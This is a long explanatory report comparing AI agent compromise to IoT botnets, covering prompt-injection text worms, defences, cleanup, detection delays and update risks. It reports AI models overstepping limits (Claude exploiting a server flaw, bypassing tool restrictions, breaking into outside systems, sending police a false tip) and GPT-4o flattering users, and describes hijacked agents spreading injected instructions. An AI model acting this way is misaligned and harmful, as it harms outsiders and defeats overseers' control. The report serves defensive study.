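The agent used exposed models for its reasoning, and did not need to infect them or persuade them to contact others. An owner could have ended the attacker's use of a model by blocking outside access to it, but the attacker could then have switched to another. Sysdig, a cloud security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed copies of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In June, Sysdig saw an attacker use an exposed model to run an automated hacking tool. Zenity Labs had seen the same thing on its own decoys that spring.

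### Has there been a Mirai for agents?

Neither case is an outbreak that spread from agent to agent. Carbonato spreads between servers through a script, and Symantec captured instructions for malware that would attack websites and computers. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper includes data from late April 2026, treat text worms among agents as a threat not yet seen outside the laboratory. Neither of these later cases contradicts that or documents an agent-to-agent outbreak close to the size of Mirai, which held 600,000 devices at its peak.

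A lack of reported outbreaks is weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than for cameras. Devices infected with Mirai scanned the whole internet, so researchers could count them from outside. Text worms would travel through email, chat groups and shared documents, which outsiders cannot monitor in the same way. A small outbreak could easily be mistaken for a few assistants behaving oddly. An outbreak on Mirai's scale would be harder to miss, especially if the agents did something visible, such as sending unwanted messages to customers.

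### Which defences lower R?

Cutting off an agent's contacts can stop a compromise from spreading even if the model remains easy to mislead. In Zha and Wang's tests, turning off an agent's messaging stopped the worm from spreading, although the agent itself stayed compromised. Turning off its ability to write files kept the compromise from lasting but not from spreading. Turning off messaging would suit an assistant that only files invoices, but one that arranges meetings needs contact with outsiders. For malware that attacks computers, Guan and colleagues recommend dividing a network into small parts and checking every request for access, though they did not test either measure.

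Written warnings make agents less likely to accept the worm, but not by enough to stop it from spreading. Zhang and colleagues added security rules from the OpenClaw community to the agents' standing instructions. General advice to be careful reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 55% on four models. The strictest rules, which told the agent never to change its own settings at a stranger's request, reduced it to 37%. With five contacts per round, a 37% success rate still produces almost two new infections each round.

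Restricting the commands an agent may run stopped all the harmful tasks in the test, which brought the worm's overall success rate down to zero. That rate is misleading, because 70% of the agents still tried to pass the worm on, compared with 76% before the restriction. These agents look healthy to their owners but can still infect others.

A sandbox stopped the worm completely. It runs the agent's tools in a closed-off area and discards any changes at the end of the session, so the worm could not install itself in the agent's permanent settings. OpenClaw already included a sandbox, but none of the 82 readable configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub had it switched on. Of those files, 51 required a login, which does not stop a text worm. People who publish their settings may not be typical users. A sandbox also discards changes that the user needs to keep. The accounting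 firm's assistant must save invoices permanently, so the firm would have to give it access to one permanent folder but not to its own settings.

Zha and Wang propose a more selective defence. It labels everything that comes from outside, along with anything the agent writes after reading it. It then refuses to load labelled files back into the model while the agent has powerful tools, and blocks risky actions after the agent has read outside text. In tests on one agent framework, the defence stopped every worm they had demonstrated. They also prove that no worm can complete its cycle, provided that the defence detects every time the agent reads outside text and never loses a label.

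They report that ordinary work continued, but they count sending messages to external systems as a risky action. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the accounting firm's assistant from answering a supplier's email it had just read. A person would have to approve the reply, or a separate program would have to clear the text first.

Faster cleanup lowers R only if the cleaned agents cannot catch the worm again immediately. Zhang and colleagues projected that if owners cleaned half of all compromised agents each round but left the weakness in place, between 37% and 58% of the network would be compromised at any time, depending on the model. When they assumed an average model and one contact per round instead of five, the same rate of cleanup ended the outbreak.

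## How can a compromised fleet be stopped and cleaned up?

A botnet's operator needs infected devices and a way to send them orders. Police can seize the command servers in a day, but the devices stay infected and vulnerable to the same attack. Cleaning them takes longer because it requires reaching every owner or every device. Defenders have tried both seizing servers and cleaning devices to stop IoT botnets, and researchers have measured some of the results.

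### The March 2026 takedown

On 19 March 2026, US Defense Department investigators seized domain names and virtual servers that the operators of the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets used to control hijacked devices. The botnets had attacked the department's network and many others. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, police in Canada and Germany moved against the operators at the same time, and 20 companies and non-profits helped, including Akamai, Google, Nokia and Synthient. Cybersecurity Dive notes that Krebs had traced Kimwolf's two lead administrators to those countries. In May, the FBI announced the arrest of a Canadian man on charges of running Kimwolf.

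The operation weakened the botnets. Nokia, which took part, reports in *One year later* (June 2026) that Kimwolf is no longer active and that the record-breaking attacks have slowed. The botnets that replaced it compete for the same devices, so each has fewer. A typical attack now comes from 20,000 to 30,000 devices, down from hundreds of thousands.

However, other botnets could still recruit the devices. Kimwolf has more than 20 successors, and Nokia counts at least as many attacks a day as before. The proxy services through which Kimwolf had entered homes moved their disrupted servers elsewhere and returned to their earlier level within weeks. In *symbiotic parasites the modern proxy ecosystem*, Lumen, another network company that helped with the takedown, also describes proxy botnets that recover quickly after a disruption.

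None of the figures for the aftermath is precise.

| Measure | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Aisuru's reported command servers | 9% of the known addresses outlasted the takedown, but within four months the total was more than double its earlier level | The addresses come from a public database that anyone can add to |
| Devices or addresses attacking each day | From about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million | The rise covers the whole year to June 2026 |
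| Devices with the diagnostic feature Kimwolf exploited open to the internet | Down by more than 500 at first, then back to the level of a year earlier | The count leaves out devices behind home routers |

The Aisuru figures come from Censys, which advises readers to trust only whether they rise or fall, not their exact values. More reports may mean there were more servers, or just that more people were looking for them after a famous takedown. Censys also says the rise to between eight and nine million came after the seizures, but according to Nokia's own account, some of it may have come earlier.

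Observers also disagree about whether the number of attacks is falling. Woollacott (2026) reports in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that their number may be falling while their intensity rises, partly because attackers now hijack cloud servers as well. Nokia sees no fall in number. Both may be right, because different companies watch different networks.

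The takedown probably kept attacks smaller for several months. The earlier attempt on Kimwolf's servers achieved less, as the botnet was back to two million devices within days. The takedown did not reduce the number of vulnerable devices, and seizing servers could not have done so.

Internet providers can also cut off a botnet's orders by blocking traffic between their customers and known command servers. Nokia describes one provider that added about 200 blocking rules to a router at the edge of its network and stopped roughly a terabit per second of outgoing attack traffic. A Latin American provider saw a similar drop as soon as it turned on filtering. Nokia sells this kind of filtering and chose the examples, so they don't show what a typical provider would gain. The devices stay infected, and they could resume attacks as soon as an operator found a command server that the rules didn't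 cover.

### Quarantine, email or no warning

The best evidence on cleaning the devices themselves comes from a randomized trial at a European internet provider with several million customers. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, ran the trial with the provider between November 2017 and April 2018. They randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups.

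The provider quarantined 40 of the customers. They could then reach only 41 approved sites, including webmail, online banking and cleanup tools. Any other address led to a page that explained the infection and listed steps to remove it. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form, but they lost this option after two quarantines in 30 days. Another 40 customers received the same advice by email and kept their normal connection. The provider did not notify the remaining 43 for two weeks.

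| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| No warning, provider's cheaper brand (outside the trial) | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| No warning, business customers (outside the trial) | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The researchers detected no effect from email. At these rates, 800 of 10,000 infected devices would still be infected after two weeks of quarantine, compared with 2,600 to 4,200 if nobody warned the owners. The fairer comparison is with 2,600, because the higher number comes from business customers, who had a different mix of devices and probably switched them off less often.

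The groups were small, so the percentages work out to only about three customers still infected in the quarantine group and 11 in the group that heard nothing. If quarantine had no effect, a gap this large in cleanup speed would still occur about 4% of the time.

A provider can also quarantine only the customers it knows are infected. This one relied on a daily list from the Shadowserver Foundation, which on a given day contained roughly a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' own monitors detected. If a provider finds 1,000 of 10,000 infections and quarantines those customers, about 80 of them stay infected, along with 2,340 of the 9,000 it missed. The total is 2,420, only 180 fewer than the 2,600 that would remain if it did nothing. The provider actually finds more than a tenth over time, because a device missing from one day's list may appear on the next. Better detection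 could still matter more than a better quarantine.

### Why did so many infections disappear?

Most of the customers who were not warned also got rid of Mirai, apparently without knowing they had it. This is partly because Mirai ran only in working memory, so a restart removed it. Çetin and colleagues confirmed this on seven devices in a laboratory.

Six of the seven devices caught Mirai again after being reconnected to the internet with their passwords unchanged. Their average times to reinfection ranged from under two minutes to 47 minutes. The seventh, a camera, was not reinfected because it refused all logins for half an hour after each wrong password.

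That result implies that customers who only unplugged the device should have been reinfected the same day, but few were. The researchers counted a customer as clean only if no sign of infection returned for another 21 days. In an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, only five showed a new infection in the following five months. Some owners had disconnected the device for good, and others had reset a router, which closed the route to it. But this doesn't explain why customers who received no warning also stayed clean, and Çetin and colleagues admit that they have no satisfactory answer.

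Quarantine seems to work by making people act, even when they don't understand the problem. About a third of the quarantined customers told the provider they had run antivirus software on their computers, which does nothing for an infected camera. They took longer to clean up the infection, but around 90% of them did so within two weeks. Roughly four in ten quarantined customers disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who only got an email. Half of the 16 email customers later reached by phone did not remember receiving the message.

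In a 2019 follow-up with 177 customers, Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues studied what people did after a warning and interviewed 95 of them (*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, 2021). Among those 95, 90% of the quarantined customers ended up with clean devices, compared with 73% of those who were emailed and 51% (23 of 45) of those who received no warning. Only 24% of the warned customers carried out all five recommended steps, but 92% did at least one.

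The follow-up's results for email were better than the trial's, but they are too limited to settle whether email works. A fault in the provider's mail server meant that only 16 customers got the email, all from the cheaper brand, and the researchers interviewed just 11. The follow-up also found that the chance of a successful cleanup fell by 54% when a home showed signs of a second kind of malware.

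### Repairing devices without asking

Some people have tried to secure devices without involving their owners. Hajime, a worm discovered in October 2016, broke into the same kinds of devices as Mirai and then closed some of the routes that Mirai used. Its unknown author left a message on the devices claiming to be securing them. Hajime ran only in working memory, so restarting a device removed the protection but not the original weakness. The author also kept control of every infected device, and the message was the only indication of how he or she would use that control.

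BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, damaged vulnerable devices so badly that many never worked again. Its creator argued that this kept them out of botnets and claimed to have disabled more than ten million, though there is no other source for that number. A destroyed camera can't be used in attacks, but its owner doesn't learn why it failed and may buy the same model again. The creator also had no way of knowing which devices people depended on.

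In August 2023, most of Mozi, then one of the largest IoT botnets, became inactive within days. The security company ESET later found that a program sent through the botnet's own control system had stopped the malware and closed some of the routes into each device. The program was signed with the operators' private key. ESET suggested that either Mozi's creators had sent it or the Chinese police had forced them to. The sender could shut down so many devices at once because they accepted any order with the right signature.

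The FBI has done something similar openly, with a court's permission. In early 2024, it used a botnet called Moobot to delete malicious files from hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence had been using, and changed the routers' settings to block remote management. Owners could reverse the change, but a router became vulnerable again if its owner did so with a factory reset and left the default password in place. Moobot itself has survived. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) describes a server that, more than two years later, held the botnet's source code and records of active attacks.

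The argument for repairing a device without its owner's consent is strongest when the owner will never notice the infection, the harm falls on strangers and the repair is reversible. A court can check those conditions in advance, which is the main difference between the FBI's operation and Hajime. Reversibility is harder to achieve with agents. Someone who deletes a malicious program from a router knows fairly well what the router will do next. Sending an agent corrective text relies on the same confusion between instructions and other material that the attacker exploited, and the sender can't predict how thousands of agents with different memories and tools will respond. Editing an agent's stored files avoids that problem, but the repairer has to read a stranger's private notes to find the harmful ones.

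### What a restart leaves behind in an agent

Mirai infections had a high natural cleanup rate because the malware did not survive a restart. Çetin and colleagues expected this to end once IoT malware could persist through restarts, and early examples had already appeared in 2018. Agent frameworks save data between restarts on purpose, so restarting a compromised agent can't be relied on to clean it.

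Suppose a hidden instruction has reached the accounting firm's assistant. The office manager notices odd behaviour, restarts the computer, and sees the assistant working normally. How much of the compromise survives the restart depends on what the instruction made the assistant do beforehand.

| What the attacker may have changed | Does a restart remove it? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the job under way | Usually | Ending the job |
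| The agent's memory | No | Restoring notes from before the attack |
| Settings and standing instructions | No | Replacing them with a trusted copy |
| Plugins | No | Deleting them and reinstalling only checked ones |
| Keys the attacker has copied | No | Revocation by the service that issued them |
| Outside accounts, such as a new forwarding rule in the mailbox | No | Checking each account separately |

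Reinstalling the model would not help in any of these rows, because a prompt injection doesn't change the weights. Reinstalling the framework may not help either if the attacker changed only the file describing the agent's role, as with Carbonato.

The original email also remains in the inbox. If the firm restores everything else and tells the assistant to catch up on the week's mail, the assistant will read the hidden instruction again. It could then be compromised again as quickly as a camera put back online with its factory password.

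### How long does detection take?

Cleanup can't start until someone notices the compromise. A flood of traffic makes a botnet obvious to its victims, but a compromised agent may be harder to detect because it can do harm by sending emails and filling in forms, which healthy agents also do.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) gives an idea of how slow detection can be. It describes actions that Anthropic's model Claude took during tests and internal work without any attacker involved. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic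 judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified each agency.

In one case, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide through their public website. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the tip to 18 July and reports that Anthropic found out more than two months later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the tip.

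Anthropic was better placed to notice problems than almost anyone who runs agents, because it made the model, ran the tests and kept the records. The accounting firm with its self-hosted assistant has only whatever logs the framework saves. A hijacked agent might also be harder to spot than one acting on its own, because an attacker has a reason to make its behaviour look normal.

A company that keeps records can at least search them for past incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. In July, a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August, which contained the fourth incident, from January.

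Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A quick scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An investigator can only do this with complete records in one place. If 10,000 businesses each host their own assistant, the logs are spread across 10,000 computers, and many owners will have deleted theirs.

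Faster detection requires checking actions as they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor for its test environments that looks for a model trying to break out or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor would have been useful in the January incident, but it watches for particular kinds of behaviour and would probably miss a polite email to the wrong recipient.

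*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that after the October cases, Anthropic also took the much blunter measure of cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This is reasonable when nobody knows which tasks will go wrong next, because it removes the dangerous ability from all of them at once. It also caused little disruption, since no customer was waiting for the results.

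### An order of response

Once someone notices the compromise, the steps below should limit the damage in most agent fleets. They are based on how agents work and on experience with IoT devices. Nobody seems to have run a trial on agents like the one with the internet provider's customers, so the share of a fleet that these steps would clean is unknown.

The first step is to stop the agents from acting, because every further action can add to the harm and any message an agent sends may compromise another agent. Stopping an agent means that its framework no longer runs tools. Deleting the agent or wiping its computer would destroy the evidence. If the operator can't stop the agents directly, blocking their outgoing connections has most of the same effect, as turning off messaging did in Zha and Wang's tests.

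The operator should then revoke the agent's keys within minutes, because copied keys keep working. The operator has to do this at the services that issued the keys, from a computer the agent never had access to. Open sessions may survive a password change, so the operator has to close those too, and remove any keys or accounts the agent created while it was compromised. New keys have to wait until the credential store is clean. If the accounting firm adds a new mailbox key before then, the attacker may collect that one too.

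Revoking access in a large fleet is quick only if each agent has its own key. If the agents share one key, cancelling it stops all of them, including the healthy ones, and an operator who fears the disruption will be tempted to wait.

Before changing anything, the operator should copy the logs, memory, settings and list of plugins to somewhere the agents cannot write. The operator needs these records to work out what happened, when it began and which outsiders to warn. Restoring an older copy of the memory first would erase the text that caused the trouble. Botnet investigators face the same problem, because restarting an infected camera removes the malware they want to study.

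The firm must next restore the agent's stored state from a copy made before the attack, which requires knowing when the attack began. Suppose the firm keeps nightly copies for 30 days. If a harmful note entered the assistant's memory 81 days before anyone noticed, as long as it took the Philadelphia police to hear about the false tip, every copy would contain the note and the firm would have to start again with an empty memory. It can limit the loss by storing invoices and other business records separately from the agent's notes.

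A trusted copy can still have the weakness that let the attacker in, so restored agents may be compromised again, as in Zhang and colleagues' projections. The operator has to remove the malicious email or plugin, or take away the permission that made it dangerous, before putting the restored agents back into service. If repairs need a person's attention and a team can repair 100 agents a day, a fleet of 10,000 takes more than three months. It makes sense to start with agents that have many contacts or can move money.

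The operator then restarts the fleet in stages to test whether the cleanup worked, bringing back a small group with few permissions, watching it, and continuing only if nothing goes wrong. The group has to be larger than one might expect. If 1% of the restored agents are still compromised, a random group of 100 will contain none of them about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A group of 300 will miss them about 5% of the time. Even if the group includes a compromised agent, the operator can detect it only if it does something visible during the test. A two-day test will not reveal an instruction that takes effect at the end of the month.

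### Who can do what?

The accounting firm can take all these steps on its own assistant if someone there knows how, but no single organisation can take them across a whole fleet unless it runs that fleet.

| Who acts | Agents run by one company on a hosted model | Self-hosted agents that call a hosted model | Self-hosted agents on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | If it also runs the agents, stops all of them, searches the logs and restores their state | Refuses requests and searches the requests it has kept | Can only warn people |
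| Framework maintainer | Supplies a fix to the company | Publishes a fix, warns owners and removes bad plugins from the marketplace | The same |
| Operator | The company handles the fleet; each customer suspends its own agents and revokes their access | Each owner stops, investigates and restores its own agent | The same |
| Network and outside services | Mail services and banks revoke keys | They revoke keys; a network or hosting company can also quarantine the machine | The same |

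A compromised fleet is easiest to stop and clean up when one company controls all of it, as Moltbook's quick repair showed. But if that company suspends the fleet by mistake, every customer's agents stop working.

A model provider has less power over self-hosted agents but could act much like the internet provider in the trial. It knows which account sends each request. If it finds signs of compromise in an account's requests, it can refuse further ones and return a message explaining why. The owner will notice when the assistant stops working, whereas half of the interviewed customers who had been warned by email did not remember the warning. But a framework that switches to another company's model would hide the refusal. The provider also sees only text, so it may confuse a hijacked assistant with a security researcher's test.

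The maintainers of an open-source framework are in a weaker position. They can delete a malicious plugin from their marketplace within minutes, which protects people who have not installed it yet. But they often have no list of the people who have already installed it, so a warning may not reach those users.

Cloud companies and internet providers can still act against agents that run on downloaded models. Many of the exposed OpenClaw agents ran on rented servers, and a cloud company could isolate such a server and notify the customer. An internet provider can also quarantine a home or office connection, although this takes the whole home or office offline.

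Blocking command servers is likely to work less well for AI agents than for cameras. A camera has no good reason to contact a botnet's command server, so a provider can block that address without harming anyone. Carbonato's operators send orders through Telegram, which millions of people use, and an attacker can also leave instructions in a shared document or on a popular website. A provider that blocks those services affects far more people than the attacker does. Blocking is more likely to work against attacks like the one MITRE describes, in which the hijacked agent took orders from a separate server.

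### What does a sudden halt cost?

The quarantine trial gives a rough idea of what happens when someone else turns off a service that people rely on. Of the 97 customers quarantined before the trial, 18 told the provider they could not work and five threatened to cancel their contracts. The angriest ran small businesses on home connections and had lost money. In the trial, where the notice was clearer, four of 40 customers could not work and one threatened to leave.

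Those customers lost their connection because of a camera or video recorder that most could do without. An agent may be doing important work. If the accounting firm's assistant prepares its clients' payroll, stopping it would be a nuisance on the 3rd of the month but would leave people unpaid on the 30th.

Operators hesitate to halt a whole fleet because the halt can cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose 100 agents in a fleet of 10,000 are compromised, and an idle agent costs its user $20 an hour. Halting the whole fleet for eight hours costs $1.6 million, which is worthwhile only if each compromised agent would otherwise do more than $16,000 of harm in that time. If the operator can narrow the suspects to 500 agents, halting only those costs $80,000 and is worthwhile above $800 of harm per compromised agent. Good detection therefore makes it cheaper to act early. An operator who can't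 tell which agents are affected has to choose between the large, certain cost of a full halt and the uncertain cost of leaving compromised agents running.

The calculation leaves out harm to strangers, which the operator may not have to pay for. It also treats the number of compromised agents as fixed. If a text worm is spreading, 100 could become several hundred while managers discuss a halt, and a halt that at first looked too expensive may be worth its cost within hours.

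Operators can restrict a compromised fleet without halting it completely. The internet provider's quarantine left webmail and banking available, so customers could still do some essential things. An agent's operator could similarly withdraw the abilities that do the most damage and leave the others. The accounting firm's assistant might keep reading and filing invoices but lose the ability to send messages or prepare payments. A household with an infected camera could keep email, but an agent that may be passing on harmful text should lose it first.

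An operator has to prepare such a reduced mode in advance, because nobody can work out during an incident which of 40 permissions an agent needs for payroll. The operator also needs people who can take over the work the agent stops doing. A bookkeeper who still prepares one payroll a year by hand could run the payroll on the 30th without the assistant. If the firm stopped employing a bookkeeper when the assistant arrived, it will be under pressure to switch the assistant back on before anyone has finished checking it.

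## How should updates be sent to a fleet that shares one model?

Cleaning a compromised agent does little good if the flaw that let the attacker in remains, and fixing it usually requires an update. An update service can reach a whole fleet within hours, so an update that is faulty or that an attacker has tampered with can do harm just as quickly.

### Owners rarely install updates by hand

Bursztein concludes from Mirai that automatic updates are the only reasonable option for devices that people set up and forget, and should be mandatory. Nine years after Mirai, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) estimated that the Aisuru botnet controlled 300,000 devices, mostly with outdated firmware, factory settings or both. Automatic updates would have helped only the devices whose makers had published a fix.

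Patch lag, the time between the release of a fix and its installation, is long for agents too. On 29 January 2026 the OpenClaw project released a version that fixed three serious flaws, including the one that let a malicious link take over an agent behind a closed panel. Techzine reported that most of the exposed copies SecurityScorecard found soon afterwards ran older versions. The project took the name OpenClaw on the day of the release, so the 78% of exposed copies whose control panels still showed an older name in early February almost certainly lacked the fix. SecurityScorecard, however, classed only 12,812 copies, about a third, as open to complete takeover. By either measure, thousands of owners had not installed the fix after more than a week.

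Exposed copies may not be typical, because these scans count a copy of OpenClaw that someone tried on a rented server and abandoned the same as one used every day. But the problem did not go away with time. The first scan after a fix normally finds the most vulnerable machines, and the number falls as owners update, but SecurityScorecard saw the number of exposed OpenClaw copies rise as new users arrived. Li and colleagues cite checks from late March that found more than 15,000 copies an attacker could take over through known flaws.

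Owners also had many fixes to keep up with. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 security advisories, or public notices of a flaw, between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came from a coordinated review that ended in mid-February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the developers were still working through the first batch, and 247 more came by mid-April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 by 15 May, or nearly six a day. At that rate, an owner who updated once a month would have fallen about 170 advisories behind between updates. The count partly reflects how many researchers were looking for flaws, since OpenClaw became famous before it had a mature process for handling their reports.

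Installing only the most serious fixes is unsafe. Suwansathit and colleagues found three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together could give an attacker control of the computer.

OpenClaw can update itself, but the feature is off by default, according to *Automatic updates* in its documentation. If an owner turns it on, each stable release is installed after a delay that varies from copy to copy. In April, OpenClaw's *Updating* gave the delay as six hours plus up to twelve more. When an update is due, the program waits up to 15 minutes for the agent to finish its work. The owner can postpone the update once, for an hour.

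### Update channels that carried harm

The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) shows why some owners hesitate to turn such a feature on. The university told users to install the January fix, but also to turn off automatic downloads for any program that updates through npm, a public library of software packages. It advised them to review each package first, because attackers had compromised several npm packages in late 2025. People also install OpenClaw through npm.

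In November 2016, 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers failed in an early case of a shared channel causing harm. Internet providers use a remote-management protocol to configure their customers' routers, and a new variant of Mirai used the same channel by attacking the part of the router that handles the protocol. Bursztein says in one sentence that the routers were compromised and in another that a failed attempt knocked them offline. The second account fits better with the trial of the variant's author, Daniel Kaye, who said he had wanted to control the routers silently and never meant to stop them working.

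XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* reports that in April 2025, operators of the Aisuru botnet broke into the server that supplied firmware to Totolink routers. Any router that then checked for an update could receive the botnet's program, so the owners at risk were those who followed the usual advice to install updates. The botnet soon passed 100,000 devices. It still had about 300,000 after Totolink's server was secure again, because fixing the server did not clean routers already infected.

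This account comes from an anonymous source, but XLab's records support parts of it. For example, the web domain that delivered the program dated from 25 April and ranked among the world's 700,000 most popular domains about a month later. The records do not show how many of the 300,000 devices joined the botnet through the update server.

Intruders have also got into the release process for AI agents. Amazon Q is a coding assistant that developers add to their editing software. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) put its installations at more than 964,000. In July 2025, an intruder used an access token with too many permissions to add malicious material to the assistant's source code. Amazon's release process automatically included it in the next version. The material reportedly contained instructions to destroy data, but AWS's *Security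 Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a syntax error kept it from running. Amazon withdrew the version, though the malicious code stayed in existing installations until their owners updated.

Another coding agent, Cline, had a similar incident on 17 February 2026. Someone used a compromised publishing token to release a version of its command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the company replaced that version about eight hours later and found nothing malicious in it. But the affected users had agent software they hadn't chosen and had no reason to keep updated.

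Cline could have prevented this. The company used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, and a stranger's text could mislead it. A researcher reported this underlying weakness on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes but cancelled the wrong token, so the exposed token still worked eight days later.

Some agents take new instructions without a software update. The plugin that connects OpenClaw agents to Moltbook instructed them to fetch a file from Moltbook's website about every four hours and follow it. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, warned that users were relying on the site's owner to stay honest and on nobody breaking in. ClawHub gives a similar warning in its automatic review of the plugin, and ClawHub's *Molt Skills* describes a copy that checks every 30 minutes. None of these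 sources reports that anyone abused the file. But whoever controlled it could have reached every agent that followed the routine within about four hours, and the agents' owners would have had no version number to notice.

Plugins can change between installations too. Wang and colleagues warn about skills that depend on other software without fixing an exact version. Two owners who install the same skill a week apart may get different code, and one may get a malicious replacement.

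A short delay reduces these risks while keeping updates automatic. If a maker withdrew a bad release after eight hours, about a sixth of a fleet on OpenClaw's April schedule would already have installed it, assuming installations were spread evenly over the twelve hours. With a full-day delay, none of the fleet would have. Somebody still has to install the release early and notice the problem, which is the purpose of a test channel. OpenClaw usually releases to volunteers on its beta channel before everyone else, although its maintainers can skip that step.

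### A model can change without an error message

A model update is harder to test than a software patch because it changes the weights, which are involved in every answer, so an attempt to improve one behavior can alter others. A patch changes particular lines of code, and its developers can concentrate on testing the functions that use them. An agent with an altered model also keeps working while making different choices, whereas a broken program often crashes or reports an error.

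*AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to list non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes fails to do so. Monitoring that covers only errors and delays doesn't detect the problem, and weeks may pass before anyone notices the pattern.

A much larger change of this kind happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations before the release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and trusted the other results.

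OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The trial with real users also measured what they liked, so it was poorly suited to detecting the problem.

The most comparable software failure is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. CrowdStrike makes security software for company computers and regularly sends those computers small files describing new threats. One of these files crashed millions of Windows machines, according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the program that checked the files let the faulty one through. The company normally released new versions of its software in stages, but it sent these files to everyone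 at once so that customers could respond quickly to new attacks.

The fault in CrowdStrike's update was obvious immediately but hard to repair, because withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. The fault in GPT-4o's update took days to recognise, but OpenAI could correct it without touching anyone's computer. An update to a self-hosted agent can be both slow to detect and hard to repair if it changes the agent's behaviour subtly and each owner has to undo it.

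An agent's behaviour can change even when its model doesn't. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes in the software around the model. One made the agent reason less by default before answering, to save time. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had done things. The third added a line to the agent's standing instructions limiting the length of its messages.

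| Update | How long the harmful version was live | Main sign of trouble | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike threat file, 2024 | 78 minutes | Crashes | About 99% of the affected software was online again ten days later |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | About five days | Users' feedback and OpenAI's monitoring | A partial fix on the third night, then a rollback that took about 24 hours |
| Claude Code, less reasoning, 2026 | 34 days | Users' complaints | Anthropic restored the old default |
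| Claude Code, forgotten reasoning, 2026 | 15 days | Users' complaints | Anthropic released a corrected version |
| Claude Code, shorter messages, 2026 | 4 days | A broader set of tests | Anthropic removed the line |

The 99% figure comes from CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), which notes that the number of connected machines normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

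The bug that erased Claude Code's reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause. The three changes had reached different users at different times, so users' reports seemed inconsistent and were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints.

Users who kept their own records had better evidence. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first. InfoQ (2026) points out that Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, though the symptoms match closely. Few owners keep records on that scale. The accounting firm would probably notice only a change in how many questions its assistant asked.

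### How many jobs does a trial need?

Testing can start before any live agent gets the update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes running the old and new versions on the same set of requests and measuring how often the outcome differs:

D = probability that version t and version t + 1 choose different outcomes for a request

An outcome here is a broad type of action, such as answering, refusing, asking a person or carrying out the task. If the accounting firm replays 500 old emails and the outcome changes for ten, D is 2%. Those changes may be improvements, so D doesn't show whether the update is good, but the firm has ten emails to read instead of 500. D also misses some serious errors. If both versions prepare a payment but the new one enters the wrong account number, D counts no change. *RADE* therefore recommends checking the answers as well, and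 adding fresh requests to the fixed set.

Next comes a staged rollout, in which the operator sends the update to a small share of the fleet and widens it only if nothing goes wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for bringing a cleaned fleet back in stages. If the update makes an agent fail in a proportion p of its jobs, and the jobs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n jobs is

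1 − (1 − p)^n

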